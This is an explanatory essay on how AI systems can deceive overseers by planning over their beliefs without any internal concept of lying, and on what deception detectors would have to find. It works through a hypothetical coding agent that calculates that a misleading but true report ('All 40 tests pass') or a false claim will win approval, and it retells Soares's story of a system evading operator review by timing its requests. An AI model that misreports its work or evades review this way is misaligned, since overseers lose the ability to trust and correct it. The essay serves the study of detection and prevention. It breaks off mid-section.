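# Deception by planning over an overseer's beliefs, without a concept of lying

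## What the claim says and the terms it needs

In AI safety research, deception means causing a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Belief-directed planning means choosing an action for its predicted effect on what an observer believes. The claim is that such planning can mislead people even when no concept of lying plays any part in it. A system might predict what its supervisors will believe after each action it could take, then choose the action that produces the most useful beliefs, without ever classifying it as lying or deception. This differs from the usual picture of a deceptive AI system, which believes one thing, asserts another, and internally registers that it is lying.

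### A coding agent with a fault to report

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software on its own, to build a booking program. The agent tests the program and finds that it loses a booking whenever two customers press "save" at the same moment. The agent must report to an overseer, the person or system that checks a model's work and can correct, retrain or stop the model. The overseer reads the report and either approves the program or sends it back. Because of its training, the agent tends to do what gets its work approved.

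The agent could describe the fault, or it could write that the program has no known faults, which is false. It could also write "All 40 tests pass", which is true because none of the tests covers two people saving at once. Or it could send the report this afternoon, before a heavier overnight test that it expects the program to fail, and truthfully write that no test has failed.

Saying that the agent "knows" about the fault means only that it would consistently describe the fault if asked about the program with nothing at stake. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), a study of lie detectors for language models, uses much the same test. It treats a model's belief as whatever the model consistently asserts under no pressure to lie.

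### Deceiving without lying

The traditional definition of lying, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. "No known faults" meets all four, but "All 40 tests pass" fails the second because the agent believes it.

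Deception is broader than lying because it doesn't require an untruth, or even a statement. A person can deceive by packing a bag as though for a holiday, or by keeping quiet. A true statement that intentionally implies a falsehood is called a palter. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Some philosophers would call Mary's answer a lie because they count any deceptive message that someone states as a lie. By their definition, the agent's remark about the 40 tests is also a lie, but it is still literally true, which is what matters for a detector that looks for falsehoods.

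Language models produce misleading statements that are literally true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports more frequent and more harmful paltering after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method in which people's ratings of answers shape the model. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, cite work in which models used strategic phrasing to shift how a reader would interpret legislation while staying literally accurate. But current benchmarks overwhelmingly target fabrication, according to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which divides deception by models into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion" (technically true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis).

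None of the four conditions for lying requires the speaker to have the concept of a lie. They concern what the speaker believes about the program and wants the listener to believe about it. So the coding agent could write "no known faults" and lie in the traditional sense even if nothing inside it classified the sentence as a lie. Definitions of deception don't require the concept either. The traditional one requires the deceiver to know or believe that the belief it causes is false. A looser one requires only that the deceiver not believe it true. Under that definition, a man with no opinion about whether a bridge is safe deceives someone if he persuades them that it is safe and it is not. *Position: Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers* (Duan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines deception by function, as behaviour that systematically induces false beliefs in ways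 that serve outcomes other than truth-telling, with or without clear intent.

### Why prediction of beliefs matters

The claim does require some theory of mind, which is the ability to represent what others believe and want and to predict what they will do. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, who applied it to any individual that imputes mental states to itself and others. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A problem to solve before building a deception detector*, tie theory of mind to strategic deception, which they say depends causally on the model's beliefs about what other agents think and what they will think in response to its actions. By that standard, a model that engineers have trained always to say that the sky is green is not strategically deceiving anyone, because it would give the same answer to everyone.

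*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) sorts such cases into three levels, adapted from Mitchell and Thompson's 1986 work on animals.

- Passive deception: a stick insect's body misleads predators, and the insect cannot stop it from doing so.
- Conditioned deception: misleading behaviour that a cue triggers, with no model of the target's beliefs. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. It may simply have learned that whining opens the door.
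- Tactical deception: misleading behaviour that the deceiver chooses because of its predicted effect on the target's mind. A poker player bluffs so that an opponent will credit the player with a better hand and fold.

The claim concerns only tactical deception. Stick insects have no concept of lying, but they don't predict beliefs either, so they aren't evidence about whether a system could predict beliefs while lacking the concept or not using it.

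Conditioned deception is hard to tell from tactical deception in practice. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to conceal something, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow.

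Their test is to change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes too. For the dog, this means checking whether it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. For the coding agent, it means letting the agent learn that the overseer has already seen the fault. An agent that writes "All 40 tests pass" out of habit will still write it, but one that chose the sentence for its effect on the overseer now has a reason to write something else.

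### Five things the agent might represent

Suppose the coding agent passes that test. A good deal remains open about what is going on inside it. It might represent any of the following:

1. that the program is faulty;
2. what the overseer will believe after each possible report;
3. the belief gap, which is the difference between what the agent believes and what it leads the overseer to believe;
4. the category "lying" or "deception", as a description of the report it is about to send (an internal representation that classifies the model's own current conduct in this way is a lie label);
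5. that such conduct is wrong.

Much of the disagreement lies in the move from the top of this list to the bottom, which is easy to make. To choose a report, the agent needs to forecast the overseer's beliefs, and it needs its knowledge of the fault to foresee what an honest report would do. It does not obviously need the belief gap. The agent chooses by comparing the overseer's likely reactions with one another, which a short calculation can make exact, and it can do this without comparing the overseer's belief with its own.

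A model can represent the difference between its own beliefs and a listener's without representing deception. Anyone who explains a bug to a colleague has to keep track of what the colleague has not yet understood, and a detector that fired on every such difference would fire constantly during honest tutoring. Classifying an act as a lie or as deception is also separate from judging it wrong. A bluff at poker is deception, but few people think it wrong, and white lies count as lies on the traditional definition, however harmless they are.

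### Looking inside a model

Whether an agent has a lie label is partly a question about its internals, and four terms recur in research on it.

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, which are its internal activity. A feature is a direction in that activity, meaning a pattern across the numbers, that tends to be active when a particular concept is involved. Angelou and Smith give the example of a "refusal direction" that reliably makes a model refuse a query. If such a direction exists, an observer can use it to tell whether the model will refuse.

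A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's internal activity. They collect labeled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, record the activity behind each, and fit a rule that separates the two groups. In a linear probe, the rule is a weighted sum of the numbers, so it takes almost no compute to run. But the rule may pick up any difference between the groups, not just the intended one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier work and found that many strongly tracked whether an answer complied with instructions, or how likely the model was to produce it. Directions that researchers build by other means can have a similar problem. Al Zami and colleagues built one from role-play about denying knowledge, and it flagged nearly every reply of "I do not know", true or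 false.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits a model's activity into many features without labelled examples. It learns to rebuild the activity from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers then read the texts on which each direction is active and give it a label, such as "deception". This label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

Steering means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. This helps to show whether the behaviour depends on some information, whereas a probe can show only that the information is present in the model's activity.

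### Three readings of "no concept of lying"

With these tools in hand, "without a concept of lying" turns out to have three readings that predict different things.

The model may lack the concept of lying, meaning that nothing in it separates lies from other statements, whoever makes them. A program built only to play poker could lack the concept in this sense. A language model is very unlikely to, since it has learned from a great deal of human writing about liars and can define lying and point it out in a story.

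Alternatively, the model may have the concept of lying but not apply it to its own plan. If shown another agent's report, the coding agent would say that "All 40 tests pass" was misleading in the circumstances. When writing its own report, it would choose the same sentence only because that report was most likely to win approval.

Alternatively, the model may apply the concept of lying without this affecting its choice. The lie label is active, but the model sends the same report it would have sent without the label.

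| Reading | Lying feature while the model reads about someone else's lie | Lying feature while it plans its own misleading report | Effect of steering on the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept missing | No such feature | No such feature | Nothing to steer |
| Concept present but unapplied | Active | Inactive | Subtracting should change little; adding might change the choice |
| Concept applied but idle | Active | Active | Little change either way |
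| Knowing liar (the usual picture) | Active | Active | Subtracting or adding may change the choice |

For language models, the most plausible version of the claim is that the model has the concept of lying but doesn't apply it. This is the version that mainly needs testing against evidence from these models. The test is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because the table is based on the assumption that the concept appears as a feature. The concept might instead be represented only tacitly, as a regularity in what the system does that no single internal variable stands for.

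Written reasoning from real models does not fit neatly into one row either. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflicted. One agent, the language model Kimi K3, had to present a choice of tasks in public without revealing what a colleague had said in private. In its reasoning, it called its framing "a slight misdirection but not a lie about anything sensitive". The model therefore classified its own conduct as a kind of deception, which counts against the unapplied reading in this instance. But it chose a milder word than "lie" and went ahead. One such passage does not show whether the classification influenced the choice or only accompanied it.

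### What a detector would have to find

Deception matters most when the person misled is a developer. Duan and colleagues argue that a system which deceives its developers weakens their ability to identify and reduce every other risk, since training, testing and monitoring all depend on what developers believe about the system. This is why there is interest in detectors that read a model's internals, and why it matters exactly what those detectors measure.

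Many detectors target false statements. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, train probes to find "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and they expressly exclude deceptive intent and statements that are misleading but true. A perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would catch "no known faults", even from an agent with no lie label, because the sentence contradicts what the agent believes. It would miss "All 40 tests pass", which is a palter, a misleading but true statement. A detector that looked for the lie label could catch the palter if the agent had classified it as deception, but it would miss both reports if the agent had classified neither as deception. Smith and colleagues describe the easiest possible case for building a detector as one where a "deception" feature must activate whenever a model deceives or lies, and they do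 not assume that such a feature exists.

A falsehood detector can be made more useful by asking the model a question afterwards and testing the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with agents that had secret side tasks. After each step they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", wrote in the answers "Yes" and "No", and compared the probe's scores for the two. On one set of sabotage scenarios, their strongest probes ranked a harmful step above an innocent one about 98.7% of the time. However, the experimenters had explicitly told those agents to do the side task, so the answer "No" denied a definite act.

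Whether the coding agent's denial is sincere would depend largely on how the question is worded. To answer "Does the program have a fault that you left out of the report?", the agent needs only its knowledge of the fault and of its own report, so a "No" would be a knowing falsehood whether or not the agent had a lie label. "Did you mislead the overseer?" also requires it to judge whether the report was misleading. If the agent has never classified the report that way, and does not do so when asked, its "No" is sincere.

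## How planning over an observer's beliefs produces deception

To mislead someone by planning over their beliefs, a system needs four things:

1. a belief of its own about the world, such as that the booking program has a fault;
2. a model of how the observer's beliefs would change after each action;
3. a prediction of what the observer would do with those beliefs;
4. a value for each outcome.

A good teacher also needs all four, so none of them is specific to deception. The formal model that fits best comes from research on teaching.

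### A model of how people show things

In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) try to explain how people demonstrate things to each other, such as how to tie a shoe. They contrast belief-directed planning with instrumental planning, which aims only to change the environment. A father who ties his daughter's shoes to get her to school is planning instrumentally. If he slows down and exaggerates the loop so that she learns, he is also planning over her beliefs.

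Their model has layers. At the bottom is an actor who ignores any audience, has a model of the world and some goals, and picks an efficient plan. Next comes an observer who watches the actor, assumes that the actor is simply pursuing a goal, and works backwards to what the world must be like. The observer does this by Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief:

new belief in a hypothesis ∝ old belief × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true

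The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Dividing each result by the total over all the hypotheses gives probabilities. The demonstrator plans with a model that contains both the world and this observer, so it can work out what the observer would infer from a movement as well as where the movement would lead.

In one experiment, 58 people steered a circle across a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Participants knew which colours were safe and which would lose them 2 points a step. Half only had to reach the goal. The other half also knew that a partner would watch their route, without seeing the score, and would then have to cross a new grid. This second group stepped on more coloured tiles and on a wider mix of colours, which gained them no points but showed the partner where it was safe to go. A model with belief goals fitted their moves much better than a purely instrumental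 model did, but it was not significantly better for the participants without an audience.

The demonstrators wanted their partners to learn the truth because the partners' points counted towards their own bonus. But in the model, a belief goal is only a preference about what the observer ends up believing, and that belief does not have to be true. Ho and colleagues mention driving a Maserati to convey one's income as another use of the model. If the preferred belief is false, the same planner will produce a misleading demonstration without any other change to the model.

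### The coding agent's three reports

The coding agent with the faulty booking program faces such a choice. Suppose the overseer is initially 60% confident that the program works and will approve it once that confidence reaches 80%. The agent knows about the fault and considers three reports: a description of the fault, the true but selective "All 40 tests pass", and the false "The program has no known faults".

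To predict the overseer's reaction, the agent needs to know how strongly the overseer takes each report as evidence. Say the overseer would expect to read "All 40 tests pass", and nothing more, 90% of the time if the program works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the overseer's new confidence:

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.82

For "no known faults", suppose the figures are 95% and 10%, since the overseer thinks few agents would write this about a broken program. The same calculation gives 0.57 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.93. Either report wins approval, but a description of the fault does not.

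Approval is worth 10 to the agent. The overseer has a 0.2 chance of later discovering the fault and what the agent did. Discovery reduces the agent's payoff by 5 if it sent the selective report and by 30 if it made the false claim. The expected payoff is therefore 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 9 for the selective report, 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 for the false claim, and 0 for the honest report. The agent sends the selective report, "All 40 tests pass", and so misleads the overseer without lying.

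It would be easy to read a preference for literal truth into this choice, but the agent has none. The selective report is just the cheapest one that does the job. With a warier overseer, who starts at 40%, the selective report no longer does it:

| Report | Overseer's confidence, starting from 0.6 | Value to the agent | Overseer's confidence, starting from 0.4 | Value to the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
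| Describes the fault | Near 0, no approval | 0 | Near 0, no approval | 0 |
| "All 40 tests pass" | 0.82, approval | 9 | 0.67, no approval | −1 |
| "No known faults" | 0.93, approval | 4 | 0.86, approval | 4 |

The −1 accounts for the chance that a selective report is discovered even if it fails to win approval. The agent now lies, and the only difference between the two cases is the overseer's initial beliefs.

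The variables in this calculation are the state of the program, the overseer's confidence, the approval threshold, the chance of discovery and some payoffs. None of them represents lying or deception. The agent also doesn't compute the belief gap, since it never subtracts the overseer's confidence from its own. It uses its knowledge of the fault to predict what an honest report would reveal and to recognize that the overseer could discover the fault later.

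The same planner is honest when honesty has the highest expected value. If the overseer is still the warier one but the chance of discovery rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the false claim is worth 10 − 12 = −2, the selective report is also worth −2, and the agent describes the fault. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), a study of vision-language models, includes this switch in its design. An agent that represents another participant's beliefs is meant to make its gestures as easy to read as possible when the two are cooperating, and to give misleading cues when they are competing for a reward. A long record of honest reports is therefore weak evidence that an agent isn't planning over its overseer's beliefs, because honest reports may simply have had the highest expected value so far.

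### Plans, habits and longer games

An agent could also come to report "All 40 tests pass" without planning. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, contrast planning with habit, which picks whatever has tended to work best before. In model-free reinforcement learning, the technical version of habit, the learner stores how well each action has worked in each situation, but not why. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, Grace may come to use it more often around him without ever thinking about his mind. Acting from habit doesn't involve predicting what will follow, which is why people keep up habits after they have stopped wanting the result.

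Planning also requires a model of what causes what, not just knowledge of what tends to go together. Suppose Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck that he thinks is in the north lot, but it has moved to the south lot. He uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, so his using that door is a good predictor of his going there. But if Grace urged him to use the south door, he would walk out of it and turn north. To get him to the south lot, she needs a causal model of his mind. With that model, she can work out that where he goes depends on where he believes the truck is, and that she can change this belief by telling him to look out of the south window.

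In a harder version of the problem, Grace wants Harold to find the truck without tipping off their officemate Luke, so she announces that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he goes to the lot and finds the truck. Grace's lie comes from the same kind of search as the window did. Telling Harold the truth would normally rank high among her options, and she drops it only because Luke would hear. Ho, Saxe and Cushman treat moral evaluation as a separate task. Harold also reasons about Grace's mind when he later decides whether the lie was a kindness or a prank, but he is solving a different problem from hers. Grace certainly knows what a lie is, but their account of how she finds the plan doesn't use that knowledge.

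Training that rewards an agent for approved work could produce habits, plans or a mixture. Planning takes a lot of computation, because the planner has to search a huge number of possible actions and compare their effects, and people turn plans they use often into habits. In new circumstances, though, a planner can find a misleading move that has never been rewarded because nobody has tried it. An agent acting from habit cannot do this. Language models do seem able to plan in this way. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 completed around 80% of tasks that required acting to produce particular beliefs in others, more than human participants did.

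A planner can also spread a deception over many steps and accept a loss at the start. Alon, Barnby and colleagues simulated a 12-round bargaining game in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024). In each round, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money, and a receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver assumes that the sender is either random or stingy. Refusing can push a stingy sender to offer more, but it is pointless against a random one.

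A sender that can simulate this receiver opens with a generous offer. A stingy sender would almost never do that, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected. An offer of money is neither true nor false, so the sender told no lies.

Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive if it "knowingly installs false belief", but their formal definition has no term for "knowingly". It requires that the policy earn the sender at least as much as any other, that the victim come to think some wrong description of the sender at least as likely as the right one, and that the victim do worse than it expected. The sender ranks policies only by what they earn. Alon and colleagues note that in cooperative games, the same influence over another's beliefs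 often consists of revealing information, since neither side gains by hiding it.

### Persuasion with no false statement

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a famous example from economics of one side steering another's decision using only true statements. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to be right, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The law requires the prosecutor to report everything an investigation finds, but the prosecutor decides what to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert.

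A perfectly revealing investigation would lead the judge to convict only the guilty 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. When the judge sees a result that points to guilt, the chance of guilt is exactly one half, so the judge convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60 people, half of whom are innocent.

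Bayes' rule allows this because it requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the starting probability of 0.3. Here the judge's belief is 0.5 in 60 of the 100 cases and 0 in the other 40, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The prosecutor raises the judge's belief only as far as a conviction requires, because making the judge more certain about some defendants would reduce the total number of convictions. The coding agent's choice looks similar, since the selective report brings the overseer's belief to 0.82 when approval requires 0.80.

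The prosecutor probably doesn't deceive anyone, though. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and puts the chance of guilt at 50%, and half of these defendants are in fact guilty. A judge who took "points to guilt" at face value would feel sure in all 60 cases and be wrong in 30. The example shows how far a planner can steer a decision with true evidence, but this becomes deception only if the observer also misunderstands how the planner chose that evidence.

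The result also depends heavily on the prosecutor's legal duty. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) removes that duty from the same example, so the prosecutor can say anything without penalty. The judge then ignores the prosecutor and acquits everyone.

The coding agent's reports are closer to free talk than to a legally binding investigation. They work only because the overseer is wrong about how the agent reports. The overseer assumed that a faulty program would lead to the bare report "All 40 tests pass" 30% of the time, but this agent, facing this overseer, sends it every time. If the overseer knew that, the report would lower its confidence slightly, from 0.60 to 0.57. The deception stops working once the overseer's estimate exceeds about 34%. The planner therefore needs an overseer who underestimates how often it sends this report when the program is faulty, and an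 overseer could correct that estimate by checking many past reports against what later came to light. Alon and colleagues propose a defence that requires even less. Their receiver stops cooperating when it sees behaviour that doesn't fit any sender it knows of, even if it can't work out what the sender is trying to do.

The prosecutor's calculation is also the same whether or not anyone describes it as lying. Kamenica and Gentzkow treat the 3 in 7 probability as a feature of an investigation that the prosecutor reports honestly. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025), which studies judges who rely on a limited sample of evidence about the prosecutor, calls the same quantity the "probability z of lying". *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gives the prosecutor's role to a language model, prompting it to reveal evidence strategically to make conviction as likely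 as possible.

### A definition based on behaviour alone

If the planner doesn't label its own behavior deceptive, someone else needs a test to decide whether it is. Some engineers judge only by the result. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a definition under which a system's policy is deceptive if an observer's inference about the system's goal is wrong in any way. This definition would include a system that confuses people by accident.

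Ward, Everitt and colleagues gave a more demanding definition in 2023, in terms of a causal model of a game, which records what each player observes and what each choice affects. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and put it to work. One agent deceives another about a proposition if three conditions hold:

- it intentionally causes the other's decision;
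- the other falsely believes the proposition;
- it does not believe the proposition itself.

The definitions of "believes" and "intentionally" also refer only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. Roughly, if the outcome were going to happen anyway, the agent would be content with the alternative.

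Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. An opponent sees its choice and decides whether to attack, which benefits the opponent only if the signaller is weak. A weak signaller would rather retreat, but it cares more about not being attacked, so its best policy is still to defend. When it does, the opponent falsely believes that it is strong and doesn't attack. If the opponent were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. It deceives its opponent, again without stating anything.

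The coding agent passes the same test. If approval were certain whatever it wrote, the honest report would be worth 10, the selective one 9 and the false one 4, so the agent would describe the fault. It therefore intends the approval. By approving, the overseer acts as though the program works, and would have acted differently on seeing the fault. The agent has seen the fault and doesn't believe that the program works. All three conditions hold, so the agent deceives the overseer, even though its calculation has no term for deception.

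### Whether the concept is already in the variables

One objection is that the agent has all the parts of deception. It holds one belief about the program, predicts that the overseer will hold the opposite one, and chooses its report because of that prediction. If it has all these parts and uses them together, the claim that it has no concept of what it is doing may be only a point about words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related argument from Wimmer and colleagues' 1983 work on child development, that deceiving someone requires the deceiver to conceive of the victim's wrong belief as a sub-goal of its own plan.

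The coding agent's sub-goal is to raise the overseer's confidence that the program works to 0.8. It would have the same sub-goal if the program did work. The agent gains nothing from the belief being false. If anything, the falsehood is a disadvantage, because the overseer could discover it.

Other plans do depend on the belief being false. Sahbane and colleagues include a second game in which the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and the other player must guess it. Nine times in ten, the signaller does best if the guess is right. The rest of the time, it does best if the guess is one higher than the true number (or 0 if the number is 2), so it has to use the true number to work out which guess it wants. Such a planner does represent the difference between the truth and what it wants the other player to believe. The objection is much stronger here than for an agent that only wants approval.

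A system can contain everything needed to compute a property without computing it. A list of exam marks determines the average, but a teacher who only reads off the highest mark has not worked out the average. Likewise, an agent that only picks the highest-valued report has not worked out whether that report is deceptive. In the experiments by Sahbane and colleagues, separate pieces of code do these two jobs. One trains the signaller to score well. The other goes through every possible situation, works out who intends and believes what, and sets a variable named "deceptive" to true or false. The signaller learned the deceptive policy in both games without using that check.

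Smith and colleagues make a similar point with chess. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that another piece behind it attacks. A program that searches through possible moves may play discovered attacks so often that an opponent can count on them, yet have no internal feature for "discovered attack". It finds each one separately through search, and represents the pattern only tacitly. Smith and colleagues don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, and offer it as proof that such a thing can exist. The coding agent's calculation likewise shows that deception can come out of a search over beliefs that has no label for lies, but it leaves open whether any real model works that way.

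The planner would use the concept if it were penalised for misleading the overseer. Suppose the agent takes 10 points off any report that it predicts would leave the overseer believing something the agent thinks false. With the original overseer, the selective report falls from 9 to −1 and the false claim from 4 to −6, so the agent describes the fault. To apply the penalty, the agent has to compare the belief it predicts each report would produce with its own. It therefore computes whether the report is misleading, and its choice depends on the answer. The dispute is more than verbal because the two planners can behave differently. Given two reports with the same expected payoff before any penalty, one misleading and one not, the plain planner would be indifferent, while the planner with the penalty would prefer the one that isn't misleading.

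Whether such a system has a concept of deception is partly a question of what we mean by "concept". Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behavior, whether or not anything inside it explicitly represents the belief. Someone who extends this view to concepts could say that any reliable deceiver has the concept of deception. But a detector that reads a model's internals needs something there to read, so for detection, the narrower question of whether the model has an internal label for lies is what matters.

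If an agent represents both the fault and the overseer's likely belief about it, a detector that can read both can compute the gap between them, even if the agent never does. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measure a similar gap from outside the model, using staged conversations such as one in which a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. The speaker may state each fact truly, state it falsely or leave it out. Their measure, belief misalignment, is how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth after the conversation than before it. Across 60 dialogues, it correlated with people's ratings of deceptiveness at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. People's judgments of deception therefore seem to follow the effect on the listener more closely than the number of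 false statements.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a model with this measure as a penalty. In the house-viewing task, its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version of the model, but its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. A separate language model did the scoring during training. We can't tell from the lower misalignment score whether the trained model learned to track what its listener wrongly believes or only picked up ways of talking that score well.

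The concept of lying may still enter the coding agent's calculation through the penalties for discovery, which are 5 after a selective report and 30 after a false claim. The penalties differ because people resent a lie more than a misleading truth. The agent could have learned from experience that overseers react badly when later findings contradict a report, which requires no concept of lying. But if it works out the reaction by imagining the overseer's state of mind, it will probably predict that the overseer will think "it lied to me". It has then represented its own report as a lie, at least in the sense of predicting that someone else will call it one. A language model dealing with people often has to predict reactions of this kind, whereas a program that bluffs at poker never does.

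## Arguments that no single deceptive thought need exist

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argues that a system could gain the advantages of deception without having a single thought that looks deceptive. He wrote the essay after talking to researchers at large AI companies who thought there was a decent chance that developers could just train AI systems not to deceive.

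Soares accepts two familiar problems with that plan. If developers can recognise deception only in a system's outputs, training will leave the thinking behind it unchanged. If they can also recognise some deceptive thoughts and train against those, they may get a system that deceives in ways their tools can't detect. But Soares thinks there is a deeper problem. Whether deceiving the operators would help a system reach its goals is a fact about the world, and developers are building systems to be good at finding useful facts and acting on them. In the booking example, "All 40 tests pass" would have won approval whether or not the agent had ever considered writing it. Training might block one way of discovering that deception would help, but a more capable system has more ways to discover it.

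### The laboratory story

Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI system designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell. The system sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its training has given it an internal mechanism that detects deceptive thinking as it begins and stops it.

1. The system checks its latest batch of instructions for possible problems and finds that longer batches have led to longer delays. The real cause is that the operators read long batches and often discard them. The mechanism treats any thought about this review as a step towards deception and blocks it, so the system sees only an unexplained delay.
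2. The system estimates a chance of more than 1% that this batch will tie up the laboratory for 200 years. It has no memory of the batches that operators discarded, so it has never learned that a rejection does little harm.
3. It looks for a pattern. Delays grow with the novelty of the instructions as well as their length, and they vary with the kind of questions the operators have been asking that day. The next thought would be about the operators, and the mechanism stops it.
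4. A part of the system that monitors progress finds that the work has stalled, without knowing why. It tries a method that has worked on many other problems, which is to restate the problem in abstract form and solve it there. The laboratory becomes a network of points and weighted links, with a goal to reach.
5. A search through the network finds a solution: wait for a particular weekday, and send the long batch only after a dozen or so much smaller requests.

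In effect, the system has found a way to avoid review. The mechanism didn't react because it had never operated on networks of points and links.

The network includes a point for each operator, and the weights on the links represent how carefully each one tends to check. So the system models what the operators do but not what they believe, unlike a belief-directed planner. The coding agent would have a reason to change its report if it learned that the overseer already knew about the fault. Soares's system can't represent that kind of information unless it affects how often someone checks.

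It's also debatable whether the system deceives anyone. The operators end up with a false belief if the small requests lull them into thinking the long batch is routine. But if they are just busy that weekday, the system has evaded them without deceiving them. This distinction matters less to Soares, who treats deception mainly as an example of broader problems in making AI systems safe.

### Which parts of the story carry the argument

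Soares calls the story "fanciful and unlikely". The bacterium, the 200 years and the weekday are invented detail, and so is the neat division of the system into parts that watch one another. The argument needs only four things to be true:

- Avoiding review helps the system reach its goal.
- The system can pick up on this through facts that aren't about review, such as delays.
- The system has general methods, such as restating a problem, that carry over from one subject to another.
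- The mechanism that blocks deceptive thoughts doesn't carry over with them.

It is hard to dispute that avoiding review can benefit a system, or that its effects leave traces. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, commented that the delay acts as a "passively externalised" representation, meaning that something in the world stands in for the thought the system cannot have. General methods that work across subjects are much of what people mean by intelligence, and developers can't train them away without severely weakening the system.

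The remaining claim, that the block won't carry over, is an empirical one about how learned aversions generalise. Soares argues that a mechanism that reacted to abstract networks might damage the system's ability to route traffic or play strategy games. Getting past an opponent's defences is the point of many games. In an extreme case, the system could write a second AI system to do the job without copying the mechanism into it, and that omission wouldn't be a deceptive thought either.

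Soares also argues that deception could appear too suddenly for developers to correct it as it grows, even though training changes a network in small steps. The method of restating problems can develop gradually on many harmless problems, then produce deception the first time the system applies it where deceiving would help. If so, successfully training a weak system not to deceive is poor evidence that a stronger one won't.

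At the end of the story, the system discovers the block. It translates its solution back into laboratory terms and finds that every step makes sense there, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why the work stalled. It then examines its own thinking, finds that thoughts on certain topics fail to run, and sets out to repair what looks like a fault.

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, asked why the system would get around its block with a network search instead of a far more mundane method. Soares thought this was a fair question and left it open. A mundane workaround would be easier for the system to find, but it would also be more likely to appear during training, when developers could deal with it.

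Soares answers the general complaint that the story is contrived by saying that a system's thoughts must be organised somehow, and that any other organisation would have some other weakness. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show how likely a system is to find the weakness. A later reviewer who counted the essay as a substantial influence still wanted the idea developed "with less reliance on stories".

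Soares sees two solutions. One is to ensure that deceiving the operators never helps the system. The coding agent's calculation contained a small example, since the agent described the fault once discovery was likely enough. The other is to ensure that the system never combines its methods in a way that reveals the benefit of deception. Soares thinks this is possible in principle but would require a far better understanding of the system's thinking than penalising overt deception does.

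### Whether an aversion to deception could keep up

Some readers thought Soares had simply given the system the wrong kind of aversion. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, a set of university course slides about the essay, Johnson and Anand pick out comments making this objection by Steven Byrnes and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both work on AI safety.

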